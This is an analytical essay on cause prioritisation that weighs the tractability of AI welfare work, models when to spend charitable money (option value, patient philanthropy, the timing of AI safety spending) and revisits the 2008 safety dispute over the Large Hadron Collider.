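An advocate of AI welfare can easily do the same. The astronomical scale belongs to the treatment of all digital minds, most of them in the far future, and nobody in the July debate had a tested way to influence that, so it falls under Kwa's exception for problems without a plan of attack. Persuading a handful of companies to adopt welfare policies may well lie within his range, but solving that narrower problem is worth only what the policies would achieve. The advocate may count the policies' effect on the far future, but has to estimate that effect instead of using the scale of the whole problem. Another of Kwa's critics guessed that attempts to steer human culture over the very long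 term differ in tractability by at least six orders of magnitude, because there is so little evidence or feedback to distinguish good attempts from useless ones.

JWS's objection that tractability "may be so low" is also weak, because it relies on the kind of "might" that JWS complained about in others, and uncertainty about tractability does not reduce it to nothing. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that if tractability is the only uncertain factor, one should put its mean into the formula. Suppose there is a 99% chance that AI welfare work achieves nothing and a 1% chance that it matches Kwa's baseline of 10% per doubling. The mean is then 0.1%, which is low but still far too high to cancel out 10⁶⁰ lives. JWS would need reason to be almost certain that the work is useless, or to think that it is about as likely to do harm as good. The possibility of harm is the more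 serious objection for AI welfare, since people who do not know what is good for a digital mind can easily get it wrong.

(The same arithmetic would let an enormous stake justify almost anything that had a tiny chance of working. This is a reason to be wary of using it to settle the matter in the advocate's favour.)

### AI welfare in 2024

In July 2024, supporters of AI welfare had a partial mechanism for improving it. People design AI systems, but nobody could say which designs would produce a being with welfare, or what would be good for that being.

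They also had a precedent in research on animals. One academic recalled that fifty years ago many experts believed only humans had welfare, and that twenty-five years ago many were confident about other mammals but sceptical about fish. Now far more of them accept that fish have it too. So research on unfamiliar minds can make progress, or at least change expert opinion. But the same academic said that people kill over 100 billion captive animals for food each year, which makes the precedent discouraging for improving welfare. The precedent also transfers poorly to AI systems, because they lack the shared biology and evolutionary past that researchers can rely on when comparing animals.

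The most encouraging evidence came from a researcher who had recently moved into the field and was working with Rob Long. The researcher had feared running out of ideas within a few months, but had a growing list of projects that seemed achievable, enough for a couple of years. The researcher reasonably called this an imperfect sign of tractability. It shows that a few more people could have found something useful to study, but not that their studies would ever make an AI system's life better. The same researcher remained highly uncertain about influencing the welfare of digital minds in the long run.

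That researcher wanted AI welfare to receive about 5% of what went to AI safety, and wanted more rigorous models before it grew further. That was a much smaller request than 5% of all effective altruist spending, and the evidence supported it better.

### The record since then

By late 2025, at least one decision-maker had acted. *The very hard problem of AI consciousness*, Transformer's report from the first conference held by Eleos, Long's research organisation, describes an AI welfare team at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had also given its model, Claude, the ability to leave distressing conversations. The reporter called this a "small, low-cost gesture", but in 2024 advocates could only hope a leading company would take such a step. It is good evidence that welfare *policy* is tractable, at least at one company and as long as it requires little of the company.

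It is much weaker evidence about welfare. Anthropic can count how often Claude leaves, but nobody at the conference had an agreed way to tell whether leaving makes Claude better off. When the reporter asked whether there was convincing evidence that AI systems are conscious, the most common answer was no, because researchers do not yet know what to look for. They also do not know where to look. If an AI system has a mind, it might belong to the model's weights (the numbers that training fixes), to the persona that users meet, or to a single conversation. The reporter wondered whether closing a chat might end a conscious life if the mind belongs to the conversation. In that case, letting Claude leave could do harm even though it was meant to help.

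Long and Jeff Sebo, the two researchers whose work JWS had been happy to see funded, also disagreed about much larger interventions. They debated whether AI safety conflicts with AI welfare. Sebo argued that, for a conscious system, safety controls would resemble imprisonment for crimes it had not committed, and alignment would resemble brainwashing. Long replied that a system shaped to want what people ask of it would do well under human control, as a dog does better than a wolf in a house. If Long is right, successful alignment work also improves AI welfare, which therefore gets far more effort than its own small budget suggests. Some of that effort would instead harm AI systems if Sebo is right.

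Company employees at the conference wanted to know what to tell their teams to do, and Transformer reports that the answer was often more basic research. So the shortage of proposals that supporters admitted to in 2024 had eased only a little. Anthropic's measure was not yet a full pilot, because it produced no feedback on the outcome that mattered.

Funding had also fallen well short of the researcher's hope that AI welfare would receive 5% as much as AI safety. In April 2026, Delaney guessed that it received 50 to 100 times less, or 1 to 2% as much. The state legislators who introduced bills to declare AI systems non-conscious were also decision-makers prepared to act, but in the opposite direction.

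More policies like Anthropic's would strengthen the evidence about what companies will agree to, but showing an effect on welfare would require a measure of welfare that researchers had reason to trust. A modest first step would be to show that two independent ways of measuring an AI system's preferences agree, even when researchers reword the questions. A company could then test whether a policy gives its systems more of what they prefer. Philosophers would still disagree about whether satisfying a preference benefits a being that feels nothing.

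## What urgency adds to the case for acting

A company that knew a welfare policy worked would still have to choose between paying for it now, paying for it later and spending the money on something else. People who argue from urgency tend to leave out the third option. Comparing all three numerically shows how much a deadline can add to the case for acting.

### Now, later or elsewhere

Suppose a foundation has one grant to make. An engineer suspects that a dam above a city is faulty. If it is, it will collapse, and people will lose a million years of healthy life. The foundation can pay for a campaign to get the dam onto the government's list of repairs, or it can give the money to a clinic, which will use it to provide 100 years of healthy life. It can also wait a year, when it will have better drawings and more allies, but the government may close the list before then.

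Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real and *V* the value at stake. Let *a* be the effect of acting now, meaning the rise in the chance of saving the city that the grant buys today if the fault is real, and *b* the effect of spending the same grant next year. The clinic's 100 years are *c*, and *w* is the chance that the list closes first. The three uses of the grant are then worth:

- elsewhere: *c*
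- now: *pVa*
- later: (1 − *w*) × max(*pVb*, *c*) + *wc*

If the list is still open next year, the foundation can choose the better of the campaign and the clinic, which is what "max" means. If the list has closed, the grant goes to the clinic.

The chance that the window closes appears only in the third line, so it lowers the value of waiting without raising the value of acting.

Suppose *p* = 0.1, *V* = 1,000,000, *c* = 100 and *b* = 0.02. Waiting is then worth 2,000 − 1,900*w*, where *w* is the chance that the list closes. If *a* = 0.01, acting now is worth 1,000. The deadline can therefore affect which option is better, since acting now is worth more than waiting only if *w* exceeds about 0.53.

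If *a* is only 0.0001, acting now is worth 10. The clinic is worth 100, and waiting is never worth less than that because the clinic will still be there. So waiting is better than acting now at every value of *w*. Even if the government is certain to close the list tonight, the foundation should fund the clinic.

The deadline can change the decision only if acting now would do more good than the clinic but less than acting next year. With these numbers, this is true when *a* is between 0.001 and 0.02. Above 0.02, the foundation should act now even if the list will never close.

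| Effect of acting now (*a*) | Value of acting now | Acting now is best if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | never best |
| 0.002 | 200 | 0.95 |
| 0.005 | 500 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.53 |
| 0.015 | 1,500 | 0.26 |
| 0.025 | 2,500 | best at every *w* |

In the July debate, JWS doubted that money could do much for AI welfare and pointed to the children whom bednets would save. Those are doubts about *a* and *c*. The warning that we may have decades or less concerns *w*, so it could be correct without answering JWS. Derek's remark that preventing a harm is far better than repairing it concerns *b*, which, like *w*, appears only in the line for waiting. Delaney's point that welfare measures are cheap now is more useful to the advocate, because it bears on *a*.

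The model is illustrative, and the foundation's numbers are invented. It also leaves out that *a* may be high for the same reason that *w* is. For example, a minister who has just asked for advice on dams will listen for a week and then move on to trains. The opportunity is both brief and unusually good, and people who speak of a "critical window" often mean both. The advocate can then justifiably claim a high *a*, but the justification is the minister's interest rather than how soon it will end.

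The model also covers campaigns that make things worse only if *a* can be negative. If the engineer has misjudged the repair and *a* is −0.001, acting now loses 100 years of healthy life on average. A deadline doesn't reduce that loss, and it leaves less time to discover the mistake.

The foundation can split the grant rather than choose once and for all, and the first pounds may do more than the last. It might also spend a little persuading the government to keep the list open, which would reduce *w*.

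### What waiting can teach

The calculation so far assumes that the foundation learns nothing about the dam by waiting. Suppose instead that inspectors will report next year on whether the fault is real. There is a 10% chance that they find a fault, which would make the campaign worth 20,000, and a 90% chance that they find the dam sound, in which case the foundation gives the grant to the clinic instead of wasting it. If the list stays open, waiting is now worth 0.1 × 20,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 2,090, which is 90 more than before. With *a* at 0.01, the foundation should act at once only if *w* exceeds about 0.55, up from 0.53.

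The change is small because the foundation would have backed the campaign next year anyway, and the report can save it only a grant worth 100. Learning whether the campaign helps can be worth much more. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the proposed repair raises the city's chances by three percentage points and a 40% chance that it lowers them by two. The average gain is one point, so acting now is still worth 1,000. Waiting is pointless if the repair will be no more effective next year and nobody will learn anything. But if the inspectors will find out whether the repair helps, the foundation can pay for it if it does and use the clinic if it doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 3,000 + 0.4 × 100 = 1,840. Acting at once is then best only if *w* exceeds about 0.48. This assumes that somebody sends the inspectors, which may itself need money now.

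Economists call this gain "option value", meaning the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about the environment, and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The standard example is a valley that somebody wants to build on. If people build on it and later learn that it was precious, they cannot restore it, but if they leave it alone this year, they can still build next year. An official who compares only today's best estimates will therefore approve too much building. The OECD calls the gain "quasi-option value" and explains that it exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

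Business investment has the same structure. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that most business investment is largely irreversible and that firms can usually delay it while they wait for news about prices and costs. He and Avinash Dixit developed the theory in a 1994 book. Fisher (1997) notes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they too found a positive option value where decisions are uncertain and irreversible. A firm can therefore be right to postpone building a factory that it expects to be profitable. Similarly, when *a* is 0.01 and *w* is low, the foundation should postpone the campaign even though it is worth ten times as much as the clinic.

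Irreversibility, which people often cite as a reason to hurry, can also be a reason to wait, because the action they recommend may be irreversible too. A power company that fits filters to its chimneys cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless, but if the government waits, the smoke may kill off a species for good. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* considers both problems. The sunk cost of a policy favours a later or weaker policy, while irreversible damage favours an earlier or stronger one. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, says that the sunk cost of the policy often has the larger effect, although his own work re-examines the balance when the damage starts at a tipping point that people can still avoid.

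Option value also depends on being able to use what one learns. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping one's options open holds if greater flexibility makes information more valuable, but can fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits now for benefits later. A report that confirms the fault a week after the list closes is worth nothing to the foundation, so the extra 90 has to be multiplied by 1 − *w*. Someone who wants to wait for better evidence about AI welfare has to show that it will arrive while companies and governments can still act on it.

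### Which work should come first

Most causes involve more than one campaign. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) considers how the value of different kinds of work changes over time when the aim is to prevent catastrophes that would destroy humanity or its prospects.

His reason for delay is that we are nearsighted about time. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may then find that AI was not the main danger, or that she picked the wrong part of the problem. Mainstream researchers might have done the work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. Starting early wasn't foolish, but it exposed her to bad luck that she could have avoided by working later, when the danger was closer and easier to see.

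Other work loses value if people put it off. A movement that is training the wrong specialists should find out before it trains more of them. A student gets more use from a degree at 22 than at 60. Money invested at a few per cent above inflation will buy twice as much labour in two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned, though, that a movement that grows too quickly may dilute its values or collapse. Work that has to happen in sequence must also start early, because each stage has to wait for the one before it, like the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this last reason, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

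Ord guessed that specific research done at once might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction might have ten times the value. In the foundation's terms, *b* is more than ten times *a* for the research, so only a very high chance that the opportunity will close could justify doing it now. For recruiting, *a* is already larger than *b*, so acting now is justified even without a deadline. Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is credible, or that gives a field enough standing to attract academics and donors. He justified this research, too, by what it does for later work.

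This advice depended on having time. In the survey Ord used, the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. He expected the best career advice to shift over the coming decades from building the movement to collecting money and influence, and then to technical work, so someone who expects AI sooner should be further along that sequence. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can pin down the date and that people should plan a portfolio of work around their uncertainty.

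A portfolio of that kind may include early work that prepares for advanced AI arriving late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building up AI safety research in China. This work is more valuable if advanced AI is a long way off, but it will probably take a long time, so even people who expect a late arrival would lose something by postponing it.

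### Patient philanthropy

Ord was comparing decades, but Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, thinks many donors should consider waiting for centuries. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he argues for investing charitable money until there is a better moment to use it.

Money that earns 7% a year roughly doubles every decade and grows nearly nine hundredfold in a century. Trammell thinks donors can expect part of this growth to be a real gain in influence, because most people prefer to have things soon and will pay more to get them sooner. In his example, a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% of the price of owning it outright, so a patient buyer can have the land for all the time after those hundred years for the other 10%. Later donors should also know more. Two hundred years ago, no donor could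 have known to pay for bednets, because nobody knew what caused malaria.

When Wiblin asked in the interview about a 1% chance every year that humanity dies out, Trammell answered that such a risk sounds urgent because we imagine being able to reduce it. If the danger were rays from space that nobody could block, it would make future money about 1% less valuable for each year of waiting and would hardly affect the best time to give. In the foundation's case, ten years of such a risk add up to a *w* of a little under 0.1, which reduces the value of waiting from 2,000 to about 1,800, still well above the 1,000 from acting now.

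Trammell's paper on the subject starts with the textbook case of a household living off its savings. As Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, sets it out, the best plan is to spend a constant share of what is left:

> share spent each year = (*r*γ − *r* + δ) ÷ γ

Here *r* is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which the household discounts the future, and γ measures how fast extra spending loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. In that case *r* cancels out and the share spent each year is δ. With γ at 1, a lone donor whose only reason to discount was a 5% risk each year of losing the chance to help would spend about 5% of the fund a year. With a 10% risk, the donor would spend about 10%. This result applies only to how quickly to spend a fund that already belongs to the cause.

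The paper's main result concerns two donors with fixed budgets who support the same cause, one more patient than the other. In the simplest settings, the impatient donor pays for everything up to some date, and the patient one pays for everything afterwards. The patient donor saves because the early years already get more money than he would have chosen to give them, so his money does more good once the other fund has run out. If the law makes a small and unusually patient donor pay out a minimum share every year, he may lose almost as much, by his own standards, as if the state had taken the whole fund. The model has no date after which giving stops working, so it cannot show that a donor should ignore a real deadline. But it suggests that one more gift today does less good when an urgent appeal has persuaded everyone else to give.

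A long-lived fund can be stolen, confiscated or drift from its founder's values. Medieval religious orders that began with vows of poverty, for example, often had palaces two hundred years later. Trammell took a quick look at foundations and religious orders of the past thousand years and put the combined risk at about 0.5% a year for those intended to last, though he called the figure very tentative. If the true rate is higher than the rate at which ordinary people discount the future, the argument for waiting that relies on their impatience fails.

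Bouchard (2025) objects in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that a donor with $10 billion could give it to poor people today and let them invest it at 7% themselves. A patient donor can reply that poor families would probably spend most of it. But the families might well be right to spend it, which makes the reply weaker than it looks.

The cost of doing good may also rise faster than the fund. At JWS's rough figure of $5,000 per life, $1 million saves 200 people today. Invested at 7% for a century, it would grow to $868 million. If poor countries had become so rich by then that saving a life cost $9 million, a typical American figure now, the larger sum would save only 96. Nobody can do even this rough calculation for preventing existential catastrophes. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which favours waiting, concedes that no simple model or finding shows how the cost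 of reducing those risks changes over time.

Trammell does accept some claims of urgency. He told Wiblin and Lempel that if AI is likely enough to transform society within about a decade, donors have a "very important and fleeting opportunity" and should take it. He thought the answer was unclear for later dates. COVID-19 did not persuade him that donors should act urgently, because he expected most of its damage to fall within a few years and governments were already eager to pay. His argument was about how much one more donor could add, which can be little even in a severe emergency.

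### A model of spending on AI safety

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate how fast donors should spend if advanced AI may end their chance to influence it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Their model has a single donor who controls all the money set aside for AI safety, about $4 billion, and wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The donor can buy research, buy influence over the companies building AI, or save. Savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence halves in under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

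The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. The first efforts achieve little, the middle ones a lot, and the last ones little again. For each possible year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance of success given the preparation done so far, discounts the result by 2% a year for other disasters, and adds up the years. Cook and Corlouer then searched for the spending plan with the highest total. The best average rates for 2022 to 2030 were roughly these:

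| Median date for AGI | Safety easy | Safety medium | Safety hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% a year | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5 to 6.5% |

"Easy" here means a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" 10% and "hard" 4%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was 3% a year or less, and concluded that donors should probably spend faster. The best plan did 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year with a median AGI forecast of 2030 and medium difficulty, but less than 2% better with a median of 2050 and hard safety, where there was little to gain from getting the timing right.

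An earlier AGI date usually means faster spending, but not always. When Cook and Corlouer reduced the starting chance of success to 0.1%, lowered the discount rate and let research largely replace influence, the best plan was to save even though the median date was 2030. Money spent at once would have stayed on the flat early part of the curve, so saving for worlds in which AGI came late did more good. The foundation's weak campaign fails for a similar reason, although in that case the money goes to a clinic instead of into savings.

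The model's 40 or so adjustable inputs were guesses. Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." He and Corlouer thought the model's greatest weakness was that it handled safety research funded by others poorly. If others fund a great deal of it, when the donor spends hardly matters.

They put the wealth behind effective altruism at $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy eighteen days after they published. At the end of that month, Cook added a version that drew most of the inputs at random from ranges and allowed the fund to shrink. In that version, the best fixed rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than 35%, but they are probably more useful to a donor who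 does not know which case applies.

Different models also give different rates. In a second model by Cook and Corlouer, the donor builds up people, skills and trust and later spends them on direct work. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan spends no more than about 3% a year at first. It also puts the greatest effort after the most likely date for AGI. A commenter on the forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so odd that it might be a reason to reject the model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an early date for AGI. It describes that model as wrong, though perhaps right in the ways that matter.

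None of these calculations compares spending on AI safety with spending on something else, such as a clinic. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model doesn't let a donor weigh AI safety against other causes. Someone persuaded that AGI is coming in 2030 could use the model to decide how fast to spend a safety budget, but would need a separate argument for how large that budget should be.

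## The 2008 collider fears and what the comparison shows

The dam example assumed a 10% chance that the fault was real. In the dispute over CERN's collider, people disagreed about the probability that the danger was real.

### The critics and the courts

The Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, is a 27-kilometre underground ring where two beams of protons travel in opposite directions and collide. Some physicists hoped the collisions would make microscopic black holes, a sign that space has hidden extra dimensions. They expected the black holes to vanish at once. The critics feared that one might settle inside the Earth and grow.

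*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law professor's history of the dispute, traces the fear to a 1999 letter in *Scientific American*. In it, Walter Wagner worried that RHIC, an earlier collider on Long Island, might make a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that this was not credible, but mentioned that the machine might instead make "strangelets", hypothetical specks of matter that some people feared could convert the whole Earth into more strangelets. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but the press reported on it anyway.

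By 2008 Wagner had turned to the LHC. He and Luis Sancho, who described himself as a leading researcher in "Time Theory", sued in Hawaii without a lawyer. In Germany, Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory at the University of Tübingen, calculated that the world might end a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. Two journals rejected his work, and a physicist CERN consulted dismissed it as invalid. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, made a more careful case. He argued that CERN's latest analysis did not rule out all risk and asked the laboratory to raise the energy in steps, though he did not predict a disaster.

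No court decided whether the collider was safe, so the rulings are not evidence either way. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the plaintiffs relied on a law that requires the federal government to study the environmental effects of its major projects. The United States had helped to pay for the LHC, but Judge Helen Gillmor found its part in the project too small for that law to apply, and dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", and suggested that politicians should settle it. A Swiss case failed because CERN has immunity there by treaty, and the European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

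### A deadline that moved

Newspapers and campaigners treated the collider's start-up in September 2008 as the last moment to act. But CERN only sent beams round the ring that month, and without collisions they could not make a black hole. During testing, a faulty electrical connection punctured the cooling system, and the escaping helium tore part of the machine from its anchors in the concrete floor. Repairs took more than a year.

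The LHC's first collisions came in November 2009. Their combined energy reached about 2.4 TeV (trillion electronvolts), only slightly more than the 2 TeV of the Tevatron, an American collider already running. The LHC did not go well above the Tevatron's energy until 30 March 2010, when two beams of 3.5 TeV collided with a combined energy of 7 TeV, half the LHC's design energy.

So the publicised deadline was about eighteen months too early. Speaking of a single moment was also misleading, because if the collisions were dangerous, each would have carried a tiny share of the risk, and stopping the machine after a month would have avoided most of it. CERN did raise the energy in steps, much as Plaga had asked, but it did so because of the accident.

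### How physicists argued that it was safe

The argument that colliders were safe changed several times. In 1999 a committee calculated that RHIC was far too weak to make a black hole, and called a machine that could do so "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. The committee had assumed that space has three dimensions. Two years later, other physicists calculated that if space has more, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and the LHC might make a black hole every second. In 2003 a panel appointed by CERN accepted this and argued instead that the black holes would evaporate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes the 1999 assurances as substantially mistaken, but adds that none of this means the LHC is dangerous.

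Stephen Hawking proposed that black holes evaporate. Quantum mechanics implies that pairs of particles keep appearing at the edge of a black hole. One of a pair may fall in while the other escapes, carrying away energy from the black hole, which shrinks. Small black holes are hotter than large ones and lose energy faster. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, put the natural timescale for a black hole made at the LHC to evaporate at about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the report that CERN commissioned before the start-up, give a second reason to expect decay that does not depend on Hawking's argument. If the particles inside protons can combine to make a black hole, the black hole can also decay into particles of the same kinds.

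But nobody had directly observed the radiation that Hawking predicted. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, co-wrote a paper that called its existence in real black holes an open question. When critics of the LHC cited the paper, he said they had missed his point, because physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate. Even so, it was worth having a safety argument that did not depend on evaporation.

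Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, seemed to provide one. Some have far more energy than anything in the LHC. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that much energy have struck the Earth since it formed, while CERN expected about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors combined. Ellis and colleagues wrote that the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme has already happened about a hundred thousand times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

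Critics found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits something stationary, whatever the collision produces keeps moving at close to the speed of light. At the LHC, two protons meet almost head-on, so their momentum largely cancels out, and some of what they produce may be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass right through the planet in a fraction of a second. In that case, the Earth's survival isn't evidence that a slow black hole would be harmless if it stayed.

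Giddings and Mangano repaired the argument in two stages, starting with electric charge. Most of these black holes would be charged at first, because the particles that form them are charged, and matter slows charged objects that pass through it. They calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses of up to about 7 TeV (physicists express such masses as energies), and that the Sun would stop much heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, which rules out danger from charged black holes.

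Only neutral black holes remained. To become neutral, a black hole would have to shed its charge through a quantum process very similar to the one that should make it evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole could lose its charge without also evaporating, but they could not strictly rule it out. Neither the Earth nor the Sun is dense enough to stop a neutral black hole, so they looked for denser objects that could.

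They found it in white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth. If cosmic rays make stable, neutral black holes, white dwarfs should have caught some and been eaten from within. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a black hole could grow inside the Earth and how slowly it could grow inside a star, choosing the gloomier assumption each time. The answer depends on the distance at which gravity begins to behave differently because of the extra dimensions:

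- If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to do serious harm to the Earth than the Sun has left to shine.
- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at any distance. With six dimensions of space and time, for example, a black hole might consume the Earth in only tens of thousands of years. But black holes would then destroy white dwarfs about as quickly, and astronomers observe some that are more than a billion years old.

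The white dwarf has to be weakly magnetic as well as old and heavy, because a strong magnetic field reduces the energy of cosmic rays before they land. Johnson counts eight that qualified. Neutron stars are denser still and would stop almost anything, but their magnetic fields are much stronger. Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars that have a companion star. Cosmic rays hit the companion, and any neutral black holes they make there can fly on into the neutron star, because a magnetic field does not affect them. Giddings and Mangano estimate that a black hole inside the neutron star would consume it within about ten million years, and such pairs can last for a billion.

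This is a strong argument, and CERN overstated it. Giddings and Mangano had concluded that there was no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues, relying largely on their work, wrote that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and the committee that reviewed both documents said they ruled out "any possibility" of danger. As Johnson points out, the risk went from insignificant to inconceivable to impossible as the papers moved up through CERN, though nobody had found any new evidence.

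### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such certainty is a mistake. Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. To get the chance that matters, we also have to allow for the argument being wrong:

> P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

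Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument is unsound.

In their example, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, and the report's one in a billion adds almost nothing to that. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure.

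The total depends on both of those thousandths. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw were one in a million, the total would be only about two in a billion. A flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking something is safe, but it does not make that thing dangerous, and we still have whatever other reasons we had.

Ord and colleagues think that flaws are common enough to worry about, and divide them into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the Earth's age because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, although they know that a mistake can kill.

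Particle physicists had made mistakes too. A 1999 paper on the safety of RHIC put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion for each year of running, but its argument had about thirty steps. A one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, more than a million times the risk it reported. RHIC had also been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that physicists had treated the Earth's survival as straightforward evidence of safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found the risk tiny.

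New doubts could lower most estimates as easily as raise them, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. The formula matters much less for ordinary risks. If a report puts a risk at 10%, a small allowance for error might change it to 10.001%.

Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. They supposed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, this meant that the chance of a disaster caused by a flaw in the safety argument had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw was only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument. They concluded that the safety report "should not be the final word", though not that the collider was dangerous.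 They asked for a further assessment by a group that included people from outside physics, but expected CERN to go ahead without one.

Their call for outside checks was reasonable, but the 0.15% was easier to defend than they allowed. Even if the white dwarf calculation contained a serious mistake, the LHC would be dangerous only if extra dimensions brought black holes within its reach, the black holes were stable, and they lost their charge by a mechanism that nobody can describe. Giddings and Mangano list these conditions and report that most physicists think stable black holes are exceedingly improbable, if not impossible. Ord and colleagues themselves praise the argument's structure, in which each part still applies if the one before it fails. If there were three independent parts, each with a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in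 a billion. That estimate is too generous, because the same two physicists wrote all three parts and a single misunderstanding could affect more than one, but it would still take several mistakes to make the LHC dangerous.

### How could a judge decide?

A judge cannot check a calculation about white dwarfs, and nearly everyone who can check it works in particle physics. Johnson proposes that courts examine how far they can trust the people who did the work, looking for four problems: defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias.

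His history gives several examples. The 1999 committee's assumption about dimensions was a problem of theory, and a Cambridge physicist later found serious mathematical errors in both of that year's safety papers on RHIC. Giddings and Mangano answered one of Plaga's two arguments but ignored the other, which concerned black holes smaller than those they had considered. All five members of CERN's 2008 review group came from its own theory division. Particle physicists also had reason to fear for their field, since the US Congress had cancelled a larger collider in 1993 after spending $2 billion on it.

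These questions help a court estimate P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, but not how likely a disaster would be if the argument failed. In the LHC's case, most of the disagreement depends on that second probability. The court also has to ask the questions about both sides, and Rössler would do badly on the first two.

Judges can ban something before it has hurt anyone. Johnson describes an American case from the 1940s in which a railway feared that a coal mine would bring a hillside down on its tracks. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The first court refused to stop the mining, but an appeal court overturned that decision. The critics of the LHC had no evidence comparable to the railway's. It was common knowledge that ground can sink when miners remove the pillars that hold it up, and the first court had accepted that slipping was probable.

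### JWS's comparison, premise by premise

JWS's imaginary alarmist of 2008 says that the world is at stake, that the chance to act is about to pass and that nobody else is listening. The first claim was right about what a disaster would have meant. The second was true of the real collider, although the date was wrong. The third was false, because CERN had commissioned two safety studies, physicists had argued about them in public, and opponents had sued on both sides of the Atlantic. That scrutiny matters because a danger that many competent people have looked for and failed to find is less likely than one that nobody has examined. AI welfare in 2024 was much closer to a danger that nobody has examined, as JWS accepted when calling it neglected.

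The collider's critics could easily have defended two of the four assumptions that urgency arguments usually leave unstated. They knew of an action that would help, since the collider could not make black holes if it stayed off. Later effort could not have replaced that action, because nobody knows how to remove a black hole from the Earth.

It is less clear whether acting would have done more good than it displaced. Leaving the LHC off would have wasted a machine that cost around $10 billion and given up whatever physicists might learn from it. Richard Posner, an American judge, attempted this comparison for RHIC in 2004 and concluded that the experiment was probably not worth the risk. The result depends mostly on the probability of disaster. The expected loss among people then alive is 6.5 deaths if that probability is one in a billion, and 6,500 if it is one in a million.

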